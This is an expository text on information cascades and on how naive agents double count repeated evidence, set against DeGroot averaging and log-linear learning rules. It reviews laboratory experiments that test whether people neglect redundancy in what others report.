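Agents in an information cascade give each earlier action the correct weight. The first two actions each have a likelihood ratio of 7/3 because each reveals a signal. Every later action has a ratio of 1 because the agent would have taken it whatever their signal. The odds that the popular action is correct therefore stay at 49/9, a probability of 84.5%, which is how often cascades are right.

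A naive observer who sees ten matching actions multiplies ten ratios of 7/3 and gets odds of about 4,800 to 1. She has double counted the first two signals, because the other eight people copied the first two.

*Learning to Unlearn* compares the two kinds of agent formally. When the prior is even and the first two agents agree, copying starts with the third agent for both kinds. From then on, only the naive agents' odds keep growing.

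| Matching actions seen | Rational odds | Naive odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 5.4 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.4 to 1 | 69 to 1 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 1 | 4,784 to 1 |

If naive agents know how accurate the signals are, they choose the same actions as rational agents in this model, so they also settle on the wrong action 15.5% of the time. Double counting doesn't change these choices, but it would change how much they would bet. After ten matching actions, a naive agent would risk $1,000 to win $1 on the popular action being right, while a rational agent would risk at most $5.44.

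Even so, each action here raises a naive observer's confidence by only one signal's worth, whereas the weights on earlier signals double at each step when actions reveal beliefs exactly.

### Announcing contrary evidence

Publishing evidence against the popular action also helps tell the two apart. Suppose ten agents have chosen high, and then everyone hears one low signal that is right with probability 0.7. A rational agent had been relying on a net two high signals and now has a net one. If her own signal is low, the evidence is balanced and she chooses low. The cascade has broken because agents are using their own signals again.

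A naive agent still counts a net nine high signals, so she ignores her own. It would take nine contrary announcements to make her use it. After a hundred matching actions it would take 99, while a rational cascade of any length breaks after one. If indifferent agents toss coins, even weaker evidence can break a rational cascade. With signals that are right 70% of the time, any announcement that is right more than 57% of the time is enough.

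After a cascade breaks, another can form, but it is more likely to form on the correct action. If the announcement correctly contradicts a wrong cascade, the agents' new signals lead them to the correct action 59% of the time. If it wrongly contradicts a correct cascade, they end up on the wrong action only 5% of the time.

Repeated announcements help rational agents even more. In a numerical example from the 1992 paper, signals are right 75% of the time and a cascade with no announcements is correct with probability 0.81. With an average of ten announcements per 1,000 agents, the probability that the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade rises to 0.98. Naive agents would benefit much less, because about a hundred agents would act between announcements, and each would add as much apparent evidence as an announcement could remove.

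An announcement made before anyone acts can make agents less accurate. If it is right 71% of the time, the first agent trusts it more than her own signal, and so does everyone after her. The whole line is then right only 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% without the announcement.

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2009), in *Fragility of information cascades*, ran a laboratory version of this test. One group of participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters had chosen, using signals that were right two thirds of the time. Other participants saw these guesses and received signals that were right four fifths of the time. In theory, the better-informed participants should always have followed their own signals. When those signals contradicted a cascade, they followed them only a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. Participants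 also reported more confidence as the number of identical guesses rose.

Naive agents would behave like this, but some growth in confidence was justified. When the less-informed participants should have ignored their own signals, they did so only about 70% of the time, so their guesses still carried some information about those signals. If those whose signals agreed with the herd always joined it, each further matching guess had a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, whereas a naive observer would use 2. Even at 1.125 per guess, a long enough run can outweigh a signal that is right 80% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that these cascades were not fragile, but it doesn't show how much of their strength came from double counting.

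### Teaching people to read the history

*Learning to Unlearn* also proposes a remedy. Before acting, each agent can pay to learn how to interpret her predecessors' actions correctly. The cost varies randomly across agents, and an agent pays if the expected improvement in her decision is worth more than the cost.

Suppose a correct action is worth 1 and the cost of the lesson is spread evenly across agents between 0 and 1. If the lesson is worth at least 0.1 to each agent, and an agent who takes it goes against a wrong herd at least 70% of the time, then it will take at most about 14 agents on average before one goes against the herd. A subsidy of 0.1 would halve this to about seven.

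But in the basic cascade model the lesson is worth nothing, because rational and naive agents make the same choices. The lesson becomes valuable when naive agents underrate contrary evidence. Suppose that after ten matching actions, everyone hears the result of a public test that is right 95% of the time and contradicts the herd. The popular action now has a 22% chance of being right, but naive agents still put that chance at 99.6%. Switching would raise an agent's chance of being right to 78%, so the agent should be willing to pay up to 0.55 for the lesson.

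Under the theorem in *Learning to Unlearn*, a cascade is broken when one educated agent acts against it, but the herd may continue. Her naive successors give her action some extra weight if they know she is educated, but they still weigh it against all the earlier copied actions. After a long run of these, many educated agents may have to dissent before the others stop following the herd.

### Richer actions and stronger signals

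Rational cascades depend on coarse actions. If an agent can choose any number between 0 and 1, and small changes in her belief lead to small changes in her choice, her action always reveals something about her signal and no cascade forms. Even in this setting, naive agents can still become certain of the wrong state, because they count early signals again at each step.

Having many options is not always enough, though. In the squared-loss example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, 49 evenly spaced options are no better than three if signals are right only 51% of the time. The first agent's belief is 0.49 or 0.51, and the nearest option is 0.5 either way, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal.

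The survey also explains why cascades occur in Banerjee's model even though agents can choose any number between 0 and 1. An agent earns nothing unless she matches the state exactly. If a predecessor may have found the right number, she does better to copy it than to choose a number close to it.

Cascades also disappear if signals are unbounded, meaning that an agent always has some chance of receiving a signal strong enough to outweigh any given odds. Someone will then eventually receive strong enough evidence to break a run of wrong actions. Rational agents therefore eventually learn the truth even with only two actions, but naive agents may not.

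An example from the survey shows why. The signal s is a number between 0 and 1, with probability density 2s in the high state and 2 − 2s in the low state, so observing it multiplies the odds on high by s/(1 − s). Suppose the state is high but the first n agents have all chosen low.

When the rational odds on the low state are r to 1, an agent chooses high only if her signal is above r/(r + 1). A low choice is therefore (r + 2)/r times as probable in the low state as in the high state, and it raises the odds from r to r + 2. The odds start at 1, so after n low choices in a row they are 2n + 1. A naive agent thinks each low choice means only that that agent's signal was below 1/2, so she multiplies the odds by 3 each time and reaches 3ⁿ.

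| Low choices so far | Rational odds on low | Chance that the next rational agent chooses high | Naive odds on low | Chance that the next naive agent chooses high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 3 | 44% |
| 2 | 5 | 31% | 9 | 19% |
| 5 | 11 | 16% | 243 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 21 | 9% | 59,049 | 0.003% |

If agents are rational, each one's chance of breaking the run falls so slowly that the sum of these chances grows without limit, so someone will break the run with probability one. If agents are naive, the chance falls by about two thirds at each step, and the sum is finite. When the state is high, there is a 10% chance that every agent in an infinite line of naive agents chooses low.

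### How rational agents still waste information

Rational agents in this example learn the truth eventually, but they may take a very long time. The probability that the first n agents are all wrong is about 1/(πn). Adding these probabilities for every n gives the expected number of agents who are wrong before the first correct one, and this sum is infinite. The sum grows very slowly, however, and comes to only about 4.5 mistakes over the first million agents.

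In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) ask whether a planner could make the expected number of mistakes finite. They use an exponent α to describe how often very strong signals occur. For small q, the probability that a signal alone would justify a belief below q is roughly proportional to q^α. The example above has α = 1. Without a planner, the expected number of mistakes is finite only if very strong signals are common enough, which means α must be below 1.

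The planner can decide how much of the history each agent sees. An agent who sees more of it makes fewer mistakes, but relies less on her own signal and so reveals less to her successors. Brandl and colleagues prove that when α is 1 or more, no way of releasing the history makes the expected number of mistakes finite.

The planner can also offer subsidies for going against the herd. To succeed, it must keep offering infinitely many agents close to the full value of a correct action, so it needs an unlimited budget to cover its offers. But it may pay out very little, because few agents accept an offer to act against strong evidence. Brandl and colleagues show that if everyone sees the full history, the expected payments can be as small as the planner likes.

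A planner who could dictate how agents respond to their signals would not need subsidies. The problem is therefore the agents' incentives, since each agent makes the best choice for herself without considering what later agents could learn from it. A mild error can even help, according to a result by Arieli and co-authors that Brandl and colleagues cite. Agents who think that other people's signals are slightly less informative than they are rely more on their own signals, which makes the expected number of mistakes finite. Naive agents err in the opposite direction when they treat copied actions as new evidence.

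Agents who act repeatedly can also waste information. In *Rational Groupthink*, every agent receives a new signal in each period, chooses an action and sees what the others chose. If the signals are Gaussian, four agents who share their signals eventually make fewer mistakes than a group of any size whose members see each other's actions but not each other's signals.

A wrong consensus can last a long time. Suppose everyone starts with the wrong action. Each agent then collects evidence for the right one, but she sees that nobody else has changed course and correctly infers that the others have not yet found strong evidence against the consensus. The private evidence she would need before dissenting therefore grows roughly in proportion to time. If the wrong consensus survives long enough, every agent's own signals will almost certainly point strongly to the right action, yet all of them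 will still choose the wrong one. In a wrong cascade in the simple model, by contrast, about 30% of the later agents have signals that support the wrong action.

The consensus can form very early. In one version of the model, the signals become weaker as the group grows, so the group's total information stays the same. Everyone in a very large group will almost certainly follow the first period's majority for any fixed number of periods, and that majority is right at most 84% of the time.

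Agents who could each dissent on the basis of new evidence have good reason to become more confident as a consensus lasts. A weak contrary announcement would not change their minds after a long consensus, so resistance to an announcement is a sign of double counting only if the earlier actions were uninformative copies.

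## How double counting differs from DeGroot averaging

Naive agents in a line add up what they hear, so each report makes them more confident. Many models of social networks instead assume that people average. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard version in 1974. Everyone starts with an opinion, and in each round everyone replaces hers with a weighted average of the previous round's opinions. If x(t) is the list of opinions in round t, the DeGroot rule is

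x(t + 1) = W x(t)

Row i of the table W contains the weights that agent i gives to each person, including herself. Each row adds up to 1, and the weights never change.

People who average can also count the same evidence more than once. This distorts their estimates much as it does for people who add, but it affects their confidence differently.

### Three people in a row

Suppose agent 2 talks with agents 1 and 3, who never talk with each other. Agents 1 and 3 each average their own opinion with agent 2's, and agent 2 averages all three. Agents 1, 2 and 3 start with independent, equally precise observations of a quantity, with values 0, 12 and 0.

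| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| Limit | 5.14 | 5.14 | 5.14 |

The pooled benchmark is 4. The group settles on 5.14 because the limit gives the three starting opinions weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call such a weight a person's influence. It equals the sum, over everyone who listens to her, of the listener's influence times the weight that listener gives her. Agent 1 gets half of her own influence and a third of agent 2's, which is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. The formula holds because the group reaches the same limit whether we start from the opinions in round 0 or those in round 1. If listening is mutual and everyone divides her attention equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of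 people she listens to, including herself, which here is 2, 3 and 2 for the three agents.

In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first person listens equally to the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third only to the second. Their influences are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The second person has more influence than the third because the third also listens to the second. If the third person listened to the first instead, the opinions might never settle, because the first person would keep swapping views with the other two.

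### Persuasion bias

The agents in the row of three make no error in the first round. Agents 1 and 3 each average two independent observations, and agent 2 reaches the pooled benchmark of 4. In general, if the starting opinions have independent Gaussian errors and everyone weights them by precision, the first round of averaging gives the same result as Bayes' rule for someone with no prior opinion.

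The error first appears in round 2, when agent 2 hears 6 from both neighbours. Each 6 is the average of a neighbour's 0 and agent 2's own 12, so she has nothing to learn from it. She averages the reports with her estimate anyway and moves from 4 to 5.33. The weight on her own observation rises from 6/18 to 8/18 because both reports already include it. She should have stayed at 4, and the other two should have adopted her estimate.

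In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) coined the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition, which is double counting by the definition used here. People have a good reason to keep listening after the first round, since agent 1 cannot learn anything about agent 3's observation before round 2, but they are wrong to keep the same weights.

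The mistake reduces accuracy only slightly in this case. The consensus is as accurate as an average of 2.88 independent observations, compared with 3 for the benchmark. But the mistake also makes a person's influence depend on her connections as well as on the quality of her information.

DeMarzo and colleagues also show that persuasion bias makes opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left-right spectrum. In the row of three, for example, the gap between agents 1 and 3 halves each round, while agent 2's distance from their midpoint shrinks to a sixth. After a few rounds, she is almost exactly halfway between them on every issue where they still differ, whatever she thought at first. The three people are then in the same order, or its reverse, on all of those issues, even if the issues are unrelated.

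### When a large crowd gets it right

Golub and Jackson study a group in which each person starts with one independent signal that is right on average, and nobody's signal is almost perfect. They prove that the group's consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks to zero. Dasaratha and He's condition for naive agents who act in sequence has the same form for the same reason.

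Suppose that one person at a hub talks with everyone, and the others talk only with her. As in the row of three, everyone weights herself and those she hears equally. In a group of n people, the hub's influence is n/(3n − 2), which is 3/7 for three people and approaches 1/3 for large groups. However large the group, the consensus can never be much more accurate than an average of nine signals. The person at the hub holds the average of all the signals after the first round, but she replaces it when she averages again in the next round.

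If the same people stood in a ring and each averaged her opinion with her two neighbours', everyone's influence would be 1/n. They would repeat information just as persistently, but everyone's equally, so the consensus would be the plain average of all the signals. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), a survey, confirms that equal influence is best when agents with equally good signals try to learn a yes-or-no state.

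According to Golub and Jackson, DeMarzo and colleagues had shown that a group of fixed size makes the best use of its information only if the weights meet an exact condition that is unlikely to hold in practice. Golub and Jackson's result is more encouraging because a large group can waste some of its information and still end up close to the truth. If listening is mutual and everyone divides her attention equally among her connections, the group fails only if someone's connections remain a substantial share of all connections as the group grows. In other networks, a small group can mislead everyone if it keeps a fixed share of everyone else's attention, even if only indirectly.

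### One line under both rules

If each agent hears everyone before her and nobody after her, the first agent has nobody to listen to and never changes her opinion. Suppose three agents start at 0, 10 and 10 and average with equal weights. Over the first three rounds, the second agent moves to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the third to 6.67, 3.89 and 2.13. Both converge to 0. However long the line is, repeated averaging brings everyone to the first agent's opinion, and the other agents' signals have no effect on the final result.

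Naive Bayesian agents, who act once and add log-odds, give the first signal half of the total weight. DeGroot agents weight it differently because they average repeatedly. If each agent in the line averaged only once, giving her own signal and each earlier report equal weight, the first signal would also have a weight of exactly 1/2 for every agent from the second onwards. The table compares agents far down the line when the signals are Gaussian and equally precise.

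| Rule | Shares of the first three signals | Independent signals that would be equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Average once | 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 | 3.4 |
| Average repeatedly | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Add log-odds once | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 3 |

So a single round of averaging wastes nearly as much information as naive addition. But an average always lies between the lowest and highest opinions, while a sum of log-odds can fall far outside that range.

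Two people with independent signals both start at a probability of 0.7. The correct combined probability is 0.845. If they average, they stay at 0.7 however long they talk. If each adds the other's log-odds to her own in every round, they reach 0.845 in the first round, 0.967 in the second and 0.999 in the third. Averaging leaves them underconfident from the start, for the same reason that a single average of two opinions went wrong in the coin example, while adding makes them overconfident from the second round onwards.

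When the opinions are estimates of a quantity, their average contains no information about confidence. People in the ring could not tell from their consensus whether it was based on ten signals or ten thousand. If they later receive new evidence, the DeGroot rule does not specify how much weight to give it.

### Log-linear rules

Between averaging and naive addition is a family of rules in which agents add log-odds but may discount them:

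new log-odds of i = log-odds from i's new signal + the sum of aᵢⱼ × previous log-odds of j

The sum covers agent i herself and everyone she hears from. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, show that agents must use such a log-linear rule if there are at least three possible states and their way of combining beliefs meets four conditions:

- **Imperfect recall.** They use only the latest beliefs they hear, not the history of those beliefs.
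- **Label neutrality.** Renaming the states makes no difference.
- **Monotonicity.** If someone they listen to raises her belief in a state at the expense of the others, they raise theirs.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Their relative odds on two states depend only on other people's relative odds on those two.

The DeGroot rule meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Suppose two engineers consider three possible causes of a fault, A, B and C. The first gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. The DeGroot rule with equal weights averages these to 35% for A and 20% for B, so A is 1.75 times as likely as B. If the second engineer had said 40%, 40% and 20%, she would still have considered A and B equally likely, but the ratio of the averages would have fallen to 1.43. Her opinion of C therefore affects how the group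 compares A with B. A log-linear rule with weights of 1/2 gives a ratio of 1.41 in both cases.

The DeGroot rule satisfies separability instead of the fourth condition, meaning that an agent's belief in a state depends only on other people's beliefs in that same state. One consequence is that if one engineer has ruled out a cause, a log-linear rule eliminates it for anyone who listens to her, but averaging does not.

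Molavi and colleagues show that Bayesian agents meet all the conditions except imperfect recall if they know the network and each hears directly from anyone whose information can reach her by two separate routes. These agents can remove overlap by subtracting old reports, which agents with imperfect recall cannot do. An earlier draft, *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2015), therefore describes DeGroot learning as a double deviation from Bayesian rationality, since it ignores history and violates the fourth condition.

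Averaging two probability distributions does average their means, contrary to what the draft says, but it gives the wrong spread. If one person's belief has mean 0 and another's has mean 10, both with variance 1, the average of the two distributions has mean 5 and variance 26. Combining them as independent evidence would give mean 5 and variance 0.5.

Imperfect recall does not always make people overconfident, because the effect depends on the weights. In one example, two agents each receive one signal per round, and all the signals are equally strong and favour the same state. Each agent gives equal weight to her own previous log-odds and the other's.

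| Sum of an agent's weights | Her log-odds after ten rounds, in units of one signal |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,023 |

The two agents have received 20 signals between them. With a sum of 1/2, they lose old evidence as fast as new evidence arrives, so they never become sure. With a sum of 2, the naive rule, the early signals dominate. With a sum of 1, their beliefs reflect only half as much evidence as they have, but they keep learning.

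Molavi and colleagues prove that these patterns are general. As long as information keeps flowing between agents, they eventually learn the state if their weights add up to 1. If the weights add up to more than 1, agents may become certain of a false state, and if the weights add up to less than 1, they stay uncertain forever. Agents who use the DeGroot rule also learn the state here if they average beliefs with weights that add up to 1 and then apply Bayes' rule to their own new signals. Even an influential hub does no lasting harm, because new signals keep arriving and their errors average out. In Golub and Jackson's crowd, each person has only one signal, so a large error at the hub is permanent.

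### Averaging in a line of yes-or-no choices

Averaging can even succeed where rational agents fail. Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *Sequential Naive Learning*, study agents who choose high or low in turn. Each sees how many of her predecessors chose each action, but not in what order. She proceeds in three steps:

1. She takes the share of her predecessors who chose high as her prior probability that the state is high.
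2. She updates this prior on her own signal by Bayes' rule.
3. She chooses high with a probability equal to her posterior, a practice called probability matching.

Suppose 70% of earlier agents chose high and signals are right 70% of the time. A high signal raises the next agent's belief that the state is high to 0.845, and a low signal lowers it to 0.5. If the state is high, she chooses high with probability 0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.74, which tends to raise the share choosing high. If the state is low, the probability is 0.60, which tends to lower the share. The share drifts towards the truth from any starting point between 0 and 1.

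Arieli and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 with any informative signals, including weak ones that would leave rational agents in a cascade. Agents do not need to know how good other people's signals are. Probability matching is the only decision rule that guarantees this result when agents average. If they chose whichever action seemed more likely to be correct, then in the example everyone would ignore their own signal once the share passed 70%, and a wrong majority could last forever.

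No decision rule can correct for the naive prior, which treats each action as a separate private signal. This prior depends on the difference between the number of high choices and the number of low ones, not on their ratio. With 7 high choices and 3 low ones, the naive prior is 0.967 and the averaging prior is 0.7. With 700 and 300, the naive prior is almost 1, while the averaging prior is still 0.7.

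However, probability matching makes each agent's choice less accurate. An agent with a posterior of 0.845 is right only 74% of the time, because she sometimes picks the action she thinks is worse. Her successors benefit because her choice still depends on her signal, but learning is slow. If we ignore random variation and start from an even split, about 28% of agents would still choose wrongly after 100 choices, and 11% after a million. A rational cascade with the same signals is wrong 15.5% of the time, and the averaging agents would need about 20,000 choices to do better.

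### When fixed weights are correct

Persuasion bias means keeping the same weights when the content of the reports has changed. If the state keeps changing, agents may have no reason to adjust them. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, study Bayesian agents who each see a private signal and their neighbours' recent estimates. New information arrives as old information goes out of date, so a neighbour's report is equally informative in every period. In equilibrium, where everyone responds correctly to everyone else's rule, each agent's estimate is a weighted sum of her signal and her neighbours' estimates, with constant weights.

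Such agents look like DeGroot agents, but their weights take account of overlap and can be negative. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2019 draft) gives an example in which many news outlets learn yesterday's state exactly from a common source, and each also has its own noisy reading of today's. A reader sees only what the outlets publish. Suppose the state was 10 yesterday and is 14 today, and half of the outlets have less noisy readings than the rest. The ordinary outlets give their readings a gain of 1/2 and publish estimates that average 12. The outlets with less noisy readings use a gain of 3/4, and their estimates average 13.

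The reader can recover today's state by doubling the better outlets' average and subtracting the ordinary one:

2 × 13 − 12 = 14

These weights work every day, whatever the state is. If all the outlets were of the same kind, the reader could not separate the new information from the old, however many she followed. Giving every outlet the better readings would therefore make her estimate worse, because she would hear only 13.

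A naive reader would give both kinds of outlet positive weights and get an estimate between 12 and 13. Her estimates would lag behind the changes every day. If the state were fixed, the outlets would all learn it from the source and report the same number, so any weights that add up to 1 would give her the right answer.

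## Whether people double count in experiments

In everyday life it is hard to tell whether someone has double counted, because nobody knows which signals reached her or by what route. In a laboratory, experimenters choose the signals and decide who sees what, so they can calculate both the correct answer and the answer a naive agent would give.

### Overlap in plain view

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally precise signal. Participants saw A's signal directly and heard about the others through three intermediaries. In the independent version, the intermediaries passed on the signals of B, C and D unchanged. In the overlapping version, each intermediary averaged the signal with A's and passed on the result. Participants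 could see exactly where this overlap came from.

In an example from an earlier draft, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2013), the four signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants with overlapping reports saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since they knew A's signal was 12, they could work out that B's was 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9, and recover the others in the same way. The four signals average 7.75, but the four reports average 9.88. Averaging the reports gives A's signal a weight of 5/8 and each of the others 1/8, which is only as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent signals.

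Enke and Zimmermann score each answer for naivety, where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the reports. Each version had 47 participants, who did ten tasks each.

| Version | Median naivety |
|---|---|
| Independent reports | 0.05 |
| Overlapping reports | 0.68 |
| Independent reports, triple pay | 0.02 |
| Overlapping reports, triple pay | 0.65 |

Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because tripling the pay made no difference. Participants also understood what the intermediaries did, since the instructions described them in detail and, before starting, participants had to calculate what an intermediary would report.

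Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people simply take any number they see at face value. They had the intermediaries multiply independent signals by 1.5, and nearly everyone corrected for it. In another version, machines added a known constant to the overlapping reports. Participants subtracted the constant but then treated the remaining numbers as independent. They had particular trouble noticing that one signal was in every report.

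Participants differed widely, which the medians do not show. In a statistical model with two types of participant, about 17% are close to the correct answer and 83% have a naivety of about 0.8. Participants did not improve over the ten tasks, but they received no feedback.

In a market version of the experiment, 288 participants traded assets worth the unknown number and learned the true value after each round. This feedback did not remove the error. When reports overlapped, prices were too high if A's signal was relatively high and too low if it was relatively low.

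These experiments show that people put too much weight on the repeated signal. They did not measure overconfidence, because participants did not say how sure they were of their estimates.

### One at a time and four at a time

The intermediaries in that task were machines that followed a known rule. When the reports come from other people, a participant also has to work out how those people reached their answers. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) tested whether people can do this, using 168 students in London. Each student's signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips. Each student saw all entries from earlier turns and tried to enter the sum of her own signal and all the signals from those turns. These sums work like log-odds in the theory, so students did not need to apply Bayes' rule.

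In half of the sessions, students took turns one at a time. The correct rule was to add their own signal to the latest entry, and three quarters of students did. From the fourth turn on, only about 4% of entries matched the fully naive rule of adding up all earlier entries. But only 17% of entries in those turns were exactly right, because a student who builds on the latest entry also adopts its errors. Students still earned £18.25 on average, more than the £16.99 they would have earned by entering only their own signals.

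In the other sessions, four students moved at once in each of six turns. In the third turn, each student should have added the four entries from the second turn to her own signal and subtracted three times the sum of the four entries from the first turn. About 35% did so. In the last three turns, which required even less intuitive subtractions, about 10% of entries followed the correct rule and 23% were fully naive.

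Eyster and colleagues estimated how much each first-turn signal influenced later entries:

| Turn | Correct weight | Weight if everyone is naive | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 125 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 625 | 19.6 |

The students were far less naive than the model's agents, but they still counted the first signals many times. In the last turn, the correct answers were mostly between 10 and 70 in absolute value, while the average entry was above 600. Students earned £14.93 on average, but would have earned £18.32 if they had ignored everyone else.

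Of the students' misses, 78% were on the side that naive reasoning predicts. Students who were merely confused should have missed about equally often in both directions. Harder arithmetic may still explain part of the difference between the two arrangements.

The good results in the single line are also weaker evidence of understanding than they look. A student can add her signal to the latest entry without thinking about redundancy, and be right if everyone before her did the same. There is no such shortcut when four people move at once.

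Even a student who understands redundancy perfectly can go wrong if others do not. In the last turn of one game, a student who followed the theoretically correct rule exactly entered −2,046 when the correct answer was −2. The rule multiplies entries from the first turn by 81 and those from the second by −27, so it greatly magnifies other people's mistakes.

### More links, less learning

Most people do not know exactly who has heard from whom. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) told participants only the probability that one person could see another. They recruited 1,040 people online, each of whom played ten rounds in groups of 40. In each round, the state was left or right with equal probability. Each participant received a Gaussian signal, saw some of their predecessors' guesses, and then guessed the state. Someone who made the best possible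 use of a single signal would be right 69.2% of the time.

Each participant saw each predecessor with probability 1/4 in 130 sparse groups and with probability 3/4 in 130 dense groups. Before collecting any data, Dasaratha and He registered the accuracy of the last eight participants as their measure of success.

Naive agents should do worse in the dense groups, where they count the early signals more often. Rational agents correct for this repetition. Dasaratha and He show that the 33rd rational agent in a dense group would be right at least 96.8% of the time, and the 40th at least 97.5%. They cannot calculate exact figures for rational agents in sparse groups, but those agents could be only slightly more accurate than the ones in dense groups.

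| Last eight in the group | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agents | 88% | 78% |
| Rational agents | Not known | At least 97% |
| Participants | 77.9% | 73.3% |

Learning from others therefore raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in sparse groups and 4.1 in dense ones, compared with using one signal. The difference between the two gains is statistically significant (p = 0.024), though a single experiment with this p-value leaves considerable uncertainty about its size.

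The last eight participants went against their own signals almost equally often in the two kinds of group, 138 times in sparse groups and 136 times in dense ones. When they did, they were right 82% of the time in sparse groups and 71% in dense ones. So they did worse in dense groups because the guesses they followed were a poorer guide, not because they followed others more often. Participants 10 to 20 were slightly more accurate in dense groups, and accuracy across all 40 positions did not differ significantly. The naive model also predicts that dense links improve accuracy early and reduce it later.

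Participants might instead have struggled to handle many guesses, even independent ones. Dasaratha and He tested this with 624 new participants. The first 32 people in each round saw only their own signals, so their guesses were independent given the state. Later participants saw each of those guesses with probability 1/4 or 3/4. This time accuracy was higher with more links, at 72.5% against 68.2% (p = 0.039). Overload is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding, although the second experiment took place three years later and its participants made noisier guesses.

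The main experiment does not show how many people were naive, or how naive they were. Dasaratha and He point out that the same pattern could appear if only some members of a group were naive, or if members only partly neglected the overlap.

### Villagers and students

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri estimated the share of people who reason in each way. They ran the same experiment with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. Groups of seven tried to work out which of two bags the experimenters had chosen. Each person drew one signal that was correct with probability 5/7. All seven then guessed at the same time, saw their neighbours' guesses, and guessed again, for about six rounds on average. Everyone had a picture of the whole network.

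The analysis compares Bayesian agents with agents who follow a yes-or-no version of the DeGroot rule, in which each person adopts the majority view among her own and her neighbours' last guesses. Because both kinds of agent would make nearly the same guesses in many networks, Chandrasekhar and colleagues chose three networks that best separate the two models.

A clan is a group whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. Suppose that three friends all know one another and each has one outside contact. If all three guess wrong in the same round, each of them sees at least three wrong guesses out of four, counting her own, so under the DeGroot rule they never change their minds. Bayesian agents might, because if an outside contact switches her guess, they can infer that she has learned something from people they cannot see.

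The other feature is a person with a neighbour who sees all her other neighbours, and possibly more people. If everyone is Bayesian and knows it, she should copy that neighbour's last guess from the third round on.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Clan stays wrong when Bayesian agents would have changed | 95% | 30% |
| Person fails to copy a better-informed neighbour | 83% | 55% |
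| Person already knows what most signals showed but changes her guess | 95% | 60% |

The share of Bayesian agents that best fits the data is 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The 40-point difference has a standard error of about 23 points, so the estimated shares alone do not firmly establish that the groups differ. The groups differ more clearly in how often clans stayed wrong, but this does not show that education caused the difference, since the two groups also differed in many other ways.

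The estimates also depend on assumptions about what a Bayesian agent would do. In both places, about 13% of second-round guesses were mistakes under either model. A person who expects such mistakes should trust her neighbours' guesses less, but the Bayesian agents in the analysis don't account for them. Chandrasekhar and colleagues could not include this adjustment because they estimated that the calculation for seven people would take about 377 million years.

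*Learning in Networks* reports similar patterns in three much larger networks. Consistent with the DeGroot rule, a wrong consensus was more likely to persist in a network with a few highly connected celebrities, and disagreement was more likely to persist in one divided into communities.

### People who trust themselves too much

Other experiments find that people follow others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments on information cascades. When the evidence favoured going against their own signals, participants failed to do so in most cases. The average participant went against her signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although she should have done so at any odds above even.

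For example, suppose two people have chosen high and the third has a low signal. If signals are right 70% of the time, the odds that her signal is wrong are 7 to 3, just enough to persuade the average participant to follow the others. If signals are right 60% of the time, the odds are only 3 to 2, and she sticks with her own signal when she should copy. According to Weizsäcker's working paper, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff when following others was best.

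In a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue that Weizsäcker's test can indicate irrational behaviour where there is none, because he estimated the prior and the accuracy of the signals from the data. But the experimenters had set both and told the participants what they were.

Dasaratha and He's second experiment also suggests that people make too little use of others' guesses. Participants with dense links saw about 24 independent guesses and were right 72.5% of the time. The people who made those guesses had followed their own signals only 82% of the time, so each guess may have had as little as a 62% chance of being right. Even then, a participant who followed the majority of 24 such guesses would have been right about 89% of the time.

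Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, tested double counting against excessive trust in one's own signal. Participants took turns stating what they believed a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and all earlier statements. If people double count, the earliest signals should have the most influence. If they are overconfident in their own signals but otherwise reason correctly, all earlier signals should have equally little influence. The results fit the overconfidence model.

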